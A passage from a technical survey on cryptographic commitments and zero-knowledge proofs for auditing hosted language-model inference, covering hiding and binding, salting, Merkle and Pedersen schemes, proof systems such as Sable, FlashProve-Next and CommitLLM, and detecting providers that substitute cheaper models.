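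This argument requires the auditor to work out the path from the record's position number. In a tree of four records, record 3 is the left record in the right pair. If the auditor let the provider choose which hashes go on the left and right, the provider could pass off record 4 as record 3. The provider should also commit to the number of records, as Xia and colleagues require, because position binding doesn't determine where the list ends.

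A polynomial commitment binds a list in another way. The provider finds a polynomial f that takes the listed values at the points 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the values 2, 1 and 4, it is

f(X) = 2X² − 7X + 7.

The commitment is based on the value of f at a secret point τ. To show that the third value is 4, the provider uses the fact that f(X) − 4 is divisible by X − 3 only if f(3) = 4. Here the quotient is 2X − 1. If τ were 10, the check would be

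f(10) − 4 = 133 = (10 − 3) × 19.

In the real scheme, nobody is supposed to know τ. The setup publishes τ, τ² and higher powers disguised as points on an elliptic curve. The provider can use these points to compute the commitment and the proof, and the auditor can check the multiplication with an operation called a pairing, without learning τ.

Someone who knew τ could cheat easily. To claim that the third value was 5, they would need a quotient whose value at τ is 132/7. They could calculate this directly, because the scheme does arithmetic modulo a large prime, where division by 7 works. Binding therefore requires the people who run the setup to destroy τ. *TensorCommitments* notes that a compromised setup breaks binding, and suggests running the setup honestly or splitting it among several parties.

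*TensorCommitments* arranges a model's intermediate values in a grid with several axes and uses a polynomial with one variable per axis, so a proof consists of one quotient per axis. With two or more axes, the same value can have several valid proofs. This would violate the definition of binding in the main text, but the proof in the appendix rules out only opening the same entry to two different values, which is what an auditor needs.

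By the developers' own measurements, the overhead is small. In a test on an A100 chip, the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 took 10.2 seconds to generate 512 tokens. The provider needed another 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97%, to produce the commitment and its proofs, mostly to fit the polynomials and compute the quotients. The auditor's work took about 12 milliseconds, including recomputing selected values. The root was 48 bytes, and the root and its opening together were 880 bytes, not counting the data for the recomputation. The setup produced 80.6 MB of public data, which the parties can reuse for every later run.

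The comparison with Merkle trees is less convincing. *TensorCommitments* tested trees with 64 children per node and up to 16.8 million leaves. The Merkle tree was the fastest to build, but checking it took about 17 seconds, against 12 milliseconds for the new scheme. An opening in a Merkle tree of that size contains 63 hashes for each of four levels, or 252 in total. An ordinary processor can check that many in well under a millisecond, so the 17 seconds probably reflect something other than checking a single path. A Merkle tree with the same number of leaves but two children per node would need only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. *TensorCommitments* also reports that its own trees become less efficient when nodes have few children.

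An ordinary binary Merkle tree seems the better choice for token records. Opening one of 512 records takes nine hashes, or 288 bytes, and the setup has no secret that could leak. Polynomial commitments are more useful when the auditor wants to check arithmetic between committed lists. In *TensorCommitments*, multiplying the commitments to two lists gives the commitment to their sum, so the auditor can check an addition without opening the numbers. But this check requires exact equality, so it can fail on ordinary floating-point addition, which rounds its results.

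### Why a rounding-tolerant digest does not bind

A digest that ignores small differences would allow for the fact that two honest machines rarely compute identical logits, but it would not bind the provider to exact values. If 2.000 and 2.001 give the same digest, the provider can open it to either value, which is enough to change the token when the random number is close to a boundary.

Digests that compress many numbers with a linear formula leave much more freedom. Take the digest

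D = z_1 + 2z_2 + 3z_3.

The logits 2, 1 and 0 and the logits 4, 0 and 0 both give D = 4, but with u = 0.70 the first list gives token B and the second gives token A. Finding such a pair takes only simple algebra. Activation-DiFR has the same weakness when used as a commitment. It compresses thousands of activations into a few numbers using a matrix the provider knows, so the provider can work out which changes to the activations leave those numbers the same. TOPLOC's fingerprint puts almost no restriction on the activations it leaves out.

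Both methods still work for their original purpose, comparison with a rerun. The provider can hash the digest so that it can't change the digest later, but the digest still can't prove which logits the provider had. It is safer to commit to the exact numbers with an ordinary hash and allow for rounding only after opening them.

Song first used a linear digest, D = Av + Br, in FlashProve-Next but later abandoned it. Here v contains the values, r is random, and A and B are public matrices. Unlike the simple formula above, such schemes allow only small whole numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a fixed number. These restrictions are thought to make it hard to find two lists with the same digest.

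Song objects that an enormous number of valid lists still share each digest, so some correct set of values always matches it, whether or not the provider ever computed one. FlashProve-Next has to prove that the provider actually holds the values, including those that nobody samples. With an ordinary hash, the security proof can recover the values from the inputs that the provider gave to the hash function. A linear digest involves no hash calls, so the proof would instead have to run the provider about 2^104 times with Song's default settings. FlashProve-Next therefore hashes every complete value, and Song would allow the linear digest only to speed up the computation, with no role in security.

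### A binding commitment to a false record

Binding does not guarantee that a record is true. Xia and colleagues tested their system on a 7-billion-weight model with false entries in the training records. The record for step 35 showed no change to the weights. The commitment was valid and the record matched it, so the auditor found the actual change, of size 0.085, only by repeating the step. Another record overstated the model's error by 0.25, which the auditor also detected only by repeating the computation.

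Even a commitment to the right model can give false confidence if the provider knows in advance what the auditor will check. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines audits in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that it performs well on a set of test data. A provider that had seen the test data beforehand could, without breaking its commitment, train a model that scored over 99% in the audit but less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Luck and colleagues therefore require test data independent of the model and its training data.

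## Hiding: keeping records secret before and during an audit

The commitment has to conceal the records from everyone who sees it, which may include the client, an outside auditor or, if the provider posts its Merkle roots in a public log, anyone. Publishing the records would bind the provider to them too, but the records of a reply depend on the client's prompt, and for a closed model they also contain things the provider keeps from the client, such as hidden instructions and logits.

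### The hiding game

A game defines hiding, as one did for binding, but here the adversary is whoever receives the commitment:

1. The adversary names two messages, m_0 and m_1.
2. The provider tosses a fair coin b, draws a salt r, and sends c = Commit(m_b, r).
3. The adversary guesses b.

Suppose an adversary chooses two messages and receives a commitment to one of them, picked at random. The scheme is hiding if no adversary with realistic computing power can guess which message was committed with probability above 1/2 + ε, where ε is negligible. Because the adversary chooses the messages, the definition covers even an adversary who already knows that the record is one of two possibilities.

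An unsalted hash fails this game because the adversary can hash m_0 and compare the result with c. If a provider commits to an acceptance bit this way, anyone can find the bit in two guesses. Finding a committed token by trying all 128,256 tokens in a vocabulary takes about 0.13 milliseconds at a billion hashes a second.

An unsalted commitment to logits can reveal the prompt if the model's weights are public, because an outsider can guess the prompt and compute the logits from it. Suppose the commitment covers the logits for the first token of a reply, and the outsider suspects that someone asked whether a certain person could sue a certain employer. With 10,000 possible names and 100 possible employers, there are a million possible prompts. The outsider runs the model on each, hashes the logits and compares the result with the commitment. At 100 prompts a second, this takes less than three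 hours. Rounding differences between machines give some accidental protection, but not when the logits match exactly, as they do in Solberg's integer-only model.

### One salt for each record

A salt of 256 random bits forces an attacker to guess the salt as well as the message. After q attempts, the chance of having tried the right salt is at most q/2^256, which is 2^−176 even for 2^80 attempts. A 128-bit salt gives a smaller safety margin, because an attacker can compare each hash with every published commitment. With 2^40 commitments to acceptance bits and 2^80 hashes, the chance of breaking at least one commitment would be about 1 in 256.

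This estimate treats the hash as a random function. Collision resistance is enough for binding but does not guarantee hiding. For example, a function that outputs the first bit of its input followed by the SHA-256 hash of the whole input is at least as collision-resistant as SHA-256, but it reveals the first bit of every record. Nobody knows of such a leak in the standard hash functions.

Each record needs its own salt because a record's Merkle path contains hashes of neighbouring records. To open record 3 of 4, the provider sends h4 and h12. If the provider had salted only the root, h4 would be a plain hash of record 4, and the auditor could guess the record and check the guess against h4. If all four records shared one salt, opening record 3 would reveal it, and the auditor could check guesses for record 4 in the same way. Hashes higher up the tree offer little protection for short records.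 If the records were unsalted acceptance bits, the auditor could find the bits in records 1 and 2 by trying all four combinations against h12.

Separate salts for 500 records take 16 KB. A provider can avoid storing them by deriving each one from a secret key with a PRF:

salt_i = PRF_K(request identifier, i).

At the audit, the provider sends salt_3 but never K. Without K, the auditor can't use salt_3 to find salt_4. The auditor doesn't need to check how the provider derived the salt, since binding holds for any salt. But the provider must not derive the salts from its sampling seed, because the auditor needs that seed to check the random numbers and could then compute the salts of all the unopened records.

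If one key generates every salt, leaking that key also exposes them all. Song notes that leaked salts would let anyone test guesses offline against a published root or model identifier. They would not help a provider cheat, because it already knows its own secrets. A provider can limit the damage by using a new key for each request and erasing it when the audit deadline passes.

FlashProve-Next adds a fresh 256-bit salt to every leaf and another to the root:

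R = H(root label, salt_R, Merkle root of the leaves).

The extra salt on the root hides which replies are empty. A reply can be empty because the client cancels before the first token or a filter blocks the request before the model runs. The tree then contains only fixed padding, so without the extra salt its root would always be the same and anyone could recognise it. With the salt, the root of an empty reply looks as random as any other.

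### What happens to the unopened records

In the hiding game, the provider never opens the commitment. During an audit, the auditor sees many commitments, chooses some of them, receives their records and salts, and may then try to learn about the unopened records. Cryptographers call this selective opening, and a scheme that is secure in the hiding game can still fail to keep the unopened records secret.

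Suppose a faulty program draws a random salt for record 1 and adds 1 for each later record. Each salt is uniformly random on its own, so each commitment passes the hiding game. But once the provider opens record 3, the auditor can compute every other salt.

Independent salts fix this flaw, but proving security in general is still difficult. A natural proof would replace the unopened commitments with commitments to dummy records and show that nobody can tell the difference. But the auditor may choose which positions to open after seeing the commitments, so this proof requires guessing those positions in advance. There are about 2^118 ways to choose 20 records out of 500. Guessing multiplies the bound on what one commitment leaks by this number, so a bound of 2^−128 weakens to 2^−10.

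Mihir Bellare, Rafael Dowsley, Brent Waters and Scott Yilek showed in 2012 that the problem goes beyond one proof. No scheme that is hiding and binding in the usual sense meets the strict definition they used, which requires that the auditor learn nothing beyond what the opened messages reveal.

Salted hashes do meet this requirement if the analysis treats the hash as an ideal random function, a case the 2012 result does not cover. The hash of an unopened record is then a random string, unrelated to anything the provider has opened, until someone guesses the record's salt. With 480 unopened records and q guesses, the chance that any guess is correct is at most 480q/2^256. No real hash is an ideal random function, but much of practical cryptography relies on the same idealisation.

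The contents of an opened record can also reveal information about other records, and no commitment scheme prevents that. Each record contains a digest of the preceding tokens. If this is a plain hash of the prompt and the text so far, an auditor who opens one record can use the digest to test guesses about the prompt. The provider can avoid this by starting the running digest with a random value that it reveals only to auditors entitled to see the prompt.

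### Why no scheme can hide and bind unconditionally

The definitions of hiding and binding both assume an adversary with realistic computing power. A scheme can provide one of these properties against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but not both.

Suppose the commitments to m and to m′ have exactly the same distribution, so that nobody can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Then for any commitment c to m, there is a salt r′ with Commit(m′, r′) = c. A provider with unlimited computing power can find r′ by trying every salt and can then open c to either message, so the scheme is not binding against such a provider.

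If no commitment can be validly opened to two different messages, the scheme cannot hide the message from an adversary with unlimited computing power. The adversary can try every message and salt until one pair gives the commitment c, and the message in that pair must be the committed one.

The argument also works if the distributions are only almost the same. Li and colleagues call a scheme statistically hiding if the distance

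Δ = ½ Σ_c |Pr[c from m] − Pr[c from m′]|

is negligible for every pair of messages. At least a fraction 1 − Δ of the commitments to m can then also be opened to m′.

A hash with a 256-bit salt and a 256-bit output is neither fully binding nor fully hiding against unlimited computing power. For another record m′, the 2^256 possible salts give 2^256 roughly random hashes, and the chance that at least one equals c is about 63%. With unlimited computing power, a provider could therefore often find a second opening, and a snooper could rule out about 37% of the wrong records. With a 512-bit salt, about 2^256 different salts map each record to each hash value. If the hash spreads its outputs evenly, the distributions of hashes for different records are then almost identical, so hiding no longer depends on limited computing power.

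### Pedersen commitments and future computers

Torben Pedersen published a scheme in 1991 that hides perfectly. It uses two public elements g and h of a group in which exponents are hard to recover, and commits to a number m with a random r as

c = g^m · h^r.

The scheme requires that nobody know the exponent x for which h = g^x. In a small example modulo 23, g = 2 and h = 8. To commit to the acceptance bit 1 with r = 6, the provider computes 2 · 8^6, which equals 3. The bit 0 with r = 10 also gives 3. For either bit, exactly one r from 0 to 10 gives 3, so the commitment contains no information about the bit.

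Anyone who knows both openings can calculate x. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps modulo 23, so the exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11, and

x = (1 − 0)/(10 − 6) = 1/4 = 3.

Here, 8 = 2^3. Cheating is therefore as hard as finding x, which nobody can do in practice for a well-chosen group with about 2^256 elements. The parties must choose h so that the provider doesn't know x, for example by hashing a public phrase into the group. To commit to a whole record, the provider can hash it and use the hash as m.

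A large quantum computer could find x with Shor's 1994 algorithm. Pedersen commitments would then no longer bind, though they would still hide. Hashes should be more secure, because the best known quantum search still needs about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit salt, and collisions would remain impractical to find.

| Commitment | Does it hide against unlimited computing power? | Does it bind against a large quantum computer? |
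|---|---|---|
| Hash with a 256-bit salt | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Hash with a 512-bit random salt | Yes, if the hash spreads its outputs evenly | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Pedersen | Yes | No |

For most audits, a commitment should stay hiding for longer than it stays binding. If the audit period ends after 90 days, a provider gains little from forging an opening in 2050, unless a court or a researcher still relies on the old records. But a prompt about an illness may be sensitive for the rest of the client's life, and anyone can copy a published root today and attack it decades later.

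This favours the hash with the longer salt, which hides records as durably as Pedersen's scheme but lacks its weakness to quantum computers. The provider would have to draw the salts at random and store them, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could recover salts derived from a PRF by trying every key. For most providers, derived 256-bit salts are probably enough. The longer salt mainly protects against a future flaw in the hash function, and neither kind keeps the records secret if someone steals the salts.

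### What an opening reveals

Hiding protects a record only until the provider opens it. To rerun the model, the auditor also needs the prompt and all earlier tokens, which may include the provider's hidden instructions and the model's hidden reasoning. An outside auditor would also see the client's prompt.

An auditor who only wants to replay the sampling step needs the logits but not the text. However, the logits may reveal the text. In *Language Model Inversion* (2024), John Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts from next-token probabilities, and it exactly recovered about a quarter of the prompts given to a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model.

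The sampling randomness also reveals information about the logits. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the noise was −0.19 for A and 1.50 for B, and the model picked B at temperature 1. Anyone who knows this can conclude that A's logit exceeded B's by at most 1.69. The actual difference was 1. More replies to the same prompt, with fresh noise, would narrow the range. Song warns that a leaked sampling key would let someone derive such constraints from every known reply, so the provider should open only the audited request's seed and never the key.

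Full logits also carry information about the model itself. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) uses the fact that nearly all current models end with the same two operations. The model normalizes its final activations, which places them on a sphere, and then multiplies them by a matrix W. The multiplication stretches and rotates the sphere, so all the model's logits lie on one high-dimensional ellipse.

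For a model with only two activations and three tokens, suppose the normalized activations are a and b, with a² + b² = 1, and the logits are

z_1 = 2a, z_2 = b, z_3 = a + b.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the logits are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4. For every prompt, the logits lie on the plane z_3 = z_1/2 + z_2 and, within that plane, on the ellipse given by (z_1/2)² + z_2² = 1. Another model would have a different plane and ellipse.

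Finlayson and colleagues generated outputs with four open models of 7 to 20 billion weights and measured each output's distance from each model's ellipse. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished two successive training checkpoints of the same model, and one generation step is enough to identify the source.

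An auditor could use this as a quick check that requires only the parameters of the last layers, not the prompt or the rest of the weights. But it wouldn't stop a dishonest provider. The signature is hard for outsiders to forge because they don't know those parameters, but the provider does and can calculate as many points on the ellipse as it likes. A provider that quantized all the earlier layers and left the last ones unchanged would also pass.

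The same geometry lets an auditor learn about a closed model from opened records. If the model has 4,096 activations in its last layer, the auditor can work out that number and the subspace containing the logits from slightly more than 4,096 full lists of logits. At one list per token, nine fully opened replies of 500 tokens would be enough.

Finding the ellipse is much harder, because it has about 8.4 million unknown parameters. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that an outsider with ordinary API access would need a number of queries proportional to d³ log d and computation proportional to d⁶, where d is the number of activations. They recovered the parameters accurately for a tiny model with d = 64 but consider the attack infeasible for production models. Opened records would make the data easier to collect, since each contains a full list of logits, but the auditor would still have to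 do the computation.

A provider that keeps only the 50 largest logits reveals far less. Each record gives the auditor 50 known numbers but introduces 4,096 unknown activations, so the auditor cannot solve for the last layer from these records. Opening the final hidden state reveals more than opening the logits, because an auditor with 4,096 linearly independent hidden states and their logits could calculate the last layer's weight matrix W by solving linear equations.

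### Proving the checks without opening the records

Instead of opening its records, a provider can prove that the committed values would pass the auditor's checks. Luck and colleagues list three properties that such proof systems need for auditing:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover always convinces the verifier.
- **Knowledge soundness:** a prover that convinces the verifier must actually have values that satisfy the statement.
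- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that such values exist.

A proof about a single Pedersen commitment shows how this is possible. Suppose the provider wants to prove that it can open c = 3 in the earlier example without revealing m = 1 or r = 6:

1. It draws random numbers a = 4 and b = 2 and sends t = g^a · h^b, which is 12 modulo 23.
2. The auditor sends a random challenge, e = 3.
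3. The provider replies with s = a + e·m = 7 and v = b + e·r = 20, which is 9 modulo 11.
4. The auditor checks that g^s · h^v = t · c^e. Both sides are 2 modulo 23.

The random values a and b mask the secrets m and r. Anyone could produce a conversation like this one without knowing them, by choosing s, v and e first and then calculating the t that makes the equation hold. The auditor therefore learns nothing from the conversation that it couldn't have generated itself. But a prover that doesn't know an opening cannot expect to answer a challenge it receives only after sending t.

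The provider must never use the same mask twice. If it used the same mask a for a second challenge of 5, it would reply s = 9, and the difference between the two replies, 2m = 2, would reveal m. Song makes the same point about the masks in FlashProve-Next, which a provider must erase after use and never restore from a backup.

Proving a language model's computation requires the same kind of argument for billions of multiplications. The provider can prove only part of it. The scheme of Guo and colleagues, for example, proves only a distance between recorded and recomputed logits. Luck and colleagues point out that for open-weight models, auditors can use a proof system without zero knowledge, which needs less computation.

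### Sable: an exact proof for open models

Sable proves that the reply is exactly what the committed weights produce from the given prompt, sampling policy and seed. It also proves that the model stopped correctly, meaning that no token before the last was a stop token and the reply either ended with one or reached the length limit. Without this condition, a server could cut any reply short and still have a valid proof.

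The prover commits to the intermediate values of the whole computation and shows that they satisfy its equations, mostly with a method called sumcheck. Suppose it claims that

g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y

adds up to 9 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. It first adds the two cases for y, which gives 7x + 1, and sends this formula. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9. The verifier then picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 36. Next the prover sends g(5, y) = 10 + 16y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26 and add up to 36. The verifier picks y = 3 and checks that g(5, 3) is 58, as the formula predicts. With 30 variables instead of two, the sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds.

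Messages like 7x + 1 reveal information about the values being summed. Sable doesn't mask these messages, as a zero-knowledge version would, so Solberg recommends it only for open-weight models. Sable's commitment to the weights also leaks them with repeated use. The prover encodes the weights with an error-correcting code that doubles their length, and any half of the encoded symbols is enough to reconstruct them. Each proof reveals four symbols at each of 153 random places in every column, which has up to 2^24 symbols. After about 19,000 proofs, which a provider publishing 10,000 a day would reach in two days, a client would have half the symbols and could calculate all the weights.

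One proof can cover several prompts, but the verifier needs to see all of them. A provider that batched requests from different clients would therefore expose each client's prompts to the others.

### FlashProve-Next: a sampled proof for closed models

FlashProve-Next is meant to keep the weights, architecture, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning secret. The client still learns what interfaces already return, such as the number of reasoning tokens. To prevent a leak like Sable's, the prover opens the encoded weights only inside the proof. The verifier knows which positions the proof checks but doesn't see their contents.

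The statement is weaker than Sable's. The provider proves that it holds a record of a computation that used the committed configuration and produced the visible reply. It also proves that less than half of the computation, weighted by the compute each part uses, falls outside the rounding tolerance, and that less than half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Compute is counted separately for reading the input and generating the reply, so the provider cannot use a long prompt to hide that it generated the reply with a model that needs less compute.

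The proof checks 105 random samples from each of three pools: the computation for the input, the computation for the reply, and the generated tokens. If half of a pool is bad, the probability that all 105 samples miss the bad half is 2^−105. A provider that makes 2^64 attempts over the service's lifetime has only about a 2^−41 chance of ever succeeding. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth would require 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times the proving work. With the threshold at one half, a provider could use a cheaper model for 49% of the tokens in every reply and never fail a proof. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as quantizing the whole model, affects far more than half.

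### Integers or ordinary floating-point numbers

Sable's exact integer arithmetic needs no tolerance, but the integer model is less accurate. Solberg reports that this model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher than that of the 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B model. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems.

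FlashProve-Next works with ordinary floating-point serving. For each sampled step, the proof recalculates the result from the engine's recorded inputs and allows an error based on how the hardware rounds. For example, if the exact result is 2, the value the engine stores in the 16-bit format bfloat16 is allowed to be off by up to about 0.008. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, errors don't build up from layer to layer.

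The tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Song tested how much attention to earlier tokens a provider could skip if it knew in advance which tokens mattered least. At 32,768 tokens, it could save 52% to 55% of the computation while staying within the tolerance. If the provider also records one extra number per attention head, the saving falls to between 33% and 37%. A real provider wouldn't know the least important tokens in advance, so these are upper limits.

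Serving also slows down. Computing sums and logits more precisely reduced a small model's throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%. Recording the intermediate values slowed a 4-billion-weight model by another 1% to 13%, depending on batch size and context length.

All the figures in this table come from the developers. Proving times for FlashProve-Next include preparing the proof, and neither system's proving times include the one-time commitment to the weights.

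| System and model | Graphics processor | Proving time | Proof size | Verification on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B, 315 samples | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 149.8 MB | 12.0 s |
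| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-4B, 6 samples | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The 8 MiB proofs come from a newer version of FlashProve-Next, and Song has not yet fully proved that this version is zero-knowledge. The older version has a written proof, but nobody has reviewed it and only parts of it are machine-checked. The run with six samples was a development test and gives little protection against cheating.

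Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to generate it, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. The older version of FlashProve-Next took about 1,000 times as long, and the newer version about 100 times as long, for a model with a fiftieth as many weights. Song therefore suggests committing to every reply but proving at most 1% of them.

Zero knowledge is probably not the main reason for the difference. Anthropic's FlashProve, a separate system despite the similar name, hides the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters and uses integers. Solberg estimates that FlashProve takes about as long per token and active parameter as Sable does for dense models. However, it doesn't check random sampling, and by default each proof covers only one token. For a large closed model served with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a trusted auditor who sees a few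 opened records is still more practical.

### When a missing proof gives something away

A provider can leak information by failing to produce a proof. Suppose honest rounding errors occasionally exceed the tolerance, and whether they do depends on the hidden instructions. A client who has narrowed the instructions to two possibilities could look for requests that would fail with one but not the other, send them, and see whether a proof arrives. Song shows that even if only one reply in 2^20 fails this way, an attacker who sends about a million requests gains a substantial advantage.

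A failure that depends on the hidden computation can leak information about it, even if the provider calls the failure an outage. A provider can safely announce outages only for reasons unrelated to the secrets, such as a crash or scheduled maintenance. A proof's timing and size can also leak information, so FlashProve-Next uses fixed-size proofs and releases them at fixed deadlines, even if they are ready earlier.

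To rule out numerical failures, Song calculates the tolerance from a bound on the rounding error of each operation, so an honest computation always passes if the hardware and software stay within those bounds. In his tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest blocks failed. But with a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, some sums used less precision than the bounds require. On one model, this put 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows outside the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. A provider using this setting would have failed to prove many honest replies, and strict zero knowledge would no longer hold.

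Sable can also fail to produce a proof when an intermediate value leaves the permitted range, but this reveals nothing new while the weights are open. If a closed model used the same function, the client would learn from each failure that some hidden value had become too large.

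## Publishing the commitment and drawing the audit afterwards

A salted root reveals nothing about the records, so the provider can give it to the client with the reply. For the audit to work, the provider must hand over the root before it learns which records it will have to open.

### The receipt and the records behind it

The provider can build the Merkle tree while the model is still generating. It hashes each record as soon as the sampler picks the token. Whenever it has two finished branches of the same size, it replaces their hashes with the hash of the pair. After five tokens, it holds one hash for tokens 1 to 4 and another for token 5. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, it never holds more than about ten hashes, so the root is ready almost as soon as the last token is generated.

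The provider sends the client the root in a receipt, which should also state the number of records, the session identifier, hashes of the prompt and the reply, the commitment to the model, and the date until which the provider will keep the records. The provider signs the receipt with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without a signature, the provider could later deny that the root was its own, or a client could accuse it using an invented root. Signatures also discourage a provider from committing to two versions of a reply, because two signed receipts with the same session identifier and different roots would prove that it had done so.

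*AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, specifies a signed receipt format for language-model inference. It assumes that the auditor already has a trusted public key, and doesn't define how providers distribute, replace or revoke keys. If a provider replaces its key every year, a client with a three-year-old receipt would still need a way to show that the old key was valid when the receipt was signed.

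The provider has to keep the records and salts until the deadline in the receipt. A server that generates 2,000 tokens a second produces about 173 million records a day. If each record stores the 50 largest logits in 400 bytes, 30 days of records take up about 2 TB. Storing the final hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B instead would take about 42 TB.

If the protocol draws the positions within seconds of the reply, the provider can delete every record that wasn't drawn, which saves most of this storage. With 60 openings per 1,000 tokens, it would keep 6% of the records. But an auditor who became suspicious later could not ask for any of the deleted ones. In *Seal, Then Sample*, an auditor can extend an audit from a few parts of the computation to all of them under the same commitments, provided the worker has kept the whole trace. The system doesn't require the worker to keep it, so a service that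 adopted the system would have to add that rule.

### CommitLLM as an example

LambdaClass' CommitLLM follows this order for open-weight models. Before the provider serves any traffic, the auditor prepares a key from the public weights. The key contains a Merkle root over the weights, the model's configuration, and secret random vectors for eight kinds of weight matrix. The provider then serves replies on its graphics processors as usual and keeps some intermediate values. Besides the items mentioned earlier, its receipt binds the deployment settings and the key-value cache, which stores the model's results for earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them.

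Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of activations. The secret vectors let the auditor check such a product without repeating it, by a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Take a matrix W with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and suppose the provider opens the input x = (5, 6) and the output y = (17, 39). If the secret vector is r = (2, 3), the auditor has computed rW = (11, 16) in advance. It now only has to check that

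(11, 16) · (5, 6) = (2, 3) · (17, 39).

Both sides equal 151. If the provider had reported (17, 40), the right side would be 154. The vector must stay secret because a provider that knew the vector could report (20, 37), which also gives 151. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 16,000 multiplications instead of 67 million.

The tested models use 8-bit whole numbers for weights and activations, so the auditor can check these products exactly. Attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the auditor repeats the calculation and accepts small differences. In contexts of more than 1,000 tokens, over 99.8% of the recalculated values differed by at most one step on the 8-bit scale, and the largest difference was 9 steps.

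In a routine audit, the provider opens the requested tokens at some of the layers, along with a sample of the cache, so the auditor has only statistical evidence that the rest of the cache is genuine. In a deep audit, the provider opens all the requested layers and the cache for all the preceding tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes about 328 KB per token in a 16-bit format, or 328 MB for 1,000 tokens.

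For the 70-billion-weight Llama, an ordinary processor needs about 1.3 milliseconds to check one token at ten layers and about 10 milliseconds to audit it fully. A routine audit of 60 tokens at ten layers would take less than a tenth of a second. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems lists this model among those measured, but LambdaClass reports the accuracy of the corrected attention check only for two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

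Keeping the trace slows generation by 12% to 14%, not counting the work of building the commitment, which LambdaClass measures separately and describes as larger. The server currently builds the commitment before it moves on, but LambdaClass suggests postponing this in production. The client would then receive the text before the root, which is harmless as long as the auditor requests nothing until the root arrives.

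### Why the root has to come first

If the auditor asks its questions before the provider has committed to anything, the provider can prepare honest answers to those questions alone. SVIP, an earlier scheme for detecting substituted models, has this weakness. Its auditor waits until the provider has served the reply, then asks for a few numbers computed from the model's hidden state with a secret matrix. A provider can therefore serve users with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when an SVIP request arrives.

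*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* closes this gap by having the provider publish the root with the reply, before the auditor opens random positions. The records contain features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, nearly all zero for any given token. The auditor scores the opened features against a public library of 96 probes with reference values from the advertised model, and a high score means a poor match.

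The experiments tested 17 attackers on three advertised models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. Some attackers fine-tuned a substitute to imitate the advertised model's features. All 17 scored above the threshold. The closest scored 4.19 against a threshold of 1.509, and a provider that invented features without running the advertised model would score at least 37. The threshold was the highest score among 112 honest runs, so the lack of false alarms in those runs isn't evidence of accuracy.

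In a matched comparison, all eleven attackers that the committed traces exposed got past an SVIP-style check. This follows largely from the set-up, since a provider that answers SVIP's requests with the genuine model will give genuine answers. But it shows how much it matters that the provider commits before the audit is drawn. The commitment adds 224 bytes per request and the slowdown given earlier.

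A provider could still serve text from a cheaper model and run the advertised model alongside it to produce the records. On the system tested, this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would gain little. That figure may overstate the time needed, because the provider could wait for the finished text and run the advertised model over it in one prefill pass, which is several times faster than generating it. Publishing the root first stops the provider from treating auditors and users differently, but only a fixed seed stops it from passing off the cheaper model's text as the advertised model's.

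### How many records to open

An audit can miss a false record simply because the draw doesn't include it. Suppose two of ten records are false and the auditor opens three. The first is honest with probability 8/10, the second with probability 7/9 and the third with probability 6/8. All three are honest with probability 0.467, so the audit finds a false record 53% of the time. With N records, b of them false and s opened, the chance of finding at least one is

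P = 1 − C(N − b, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The table gives the results for a reply of 1,000 tokens, assuming that the auditor recognises a false record when it sees one.

| False records among 1,000 | Chance that 60 openings include one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 950 |
| 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 50 | 96% | 57 |
| 200 | 99.9999% | 14 |

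The row with 50 false records corresponds to laundering under a fixed seed. If the cheap model and the advertised one pick the same token 95% of the time, about 50 tokens in 1,000 will differ from the advertised model's choice.

Random sampling is much less likely to catch a provider that changes only one word. If a model answers a legal question and the provider removes a "not", 60 random openings will probably miss it. But the client can read the reply and, after receiving the root, ask for the records of the tokens that matter most to it. It should still draw others at random, because the provider can guess which tokens a client will care about.

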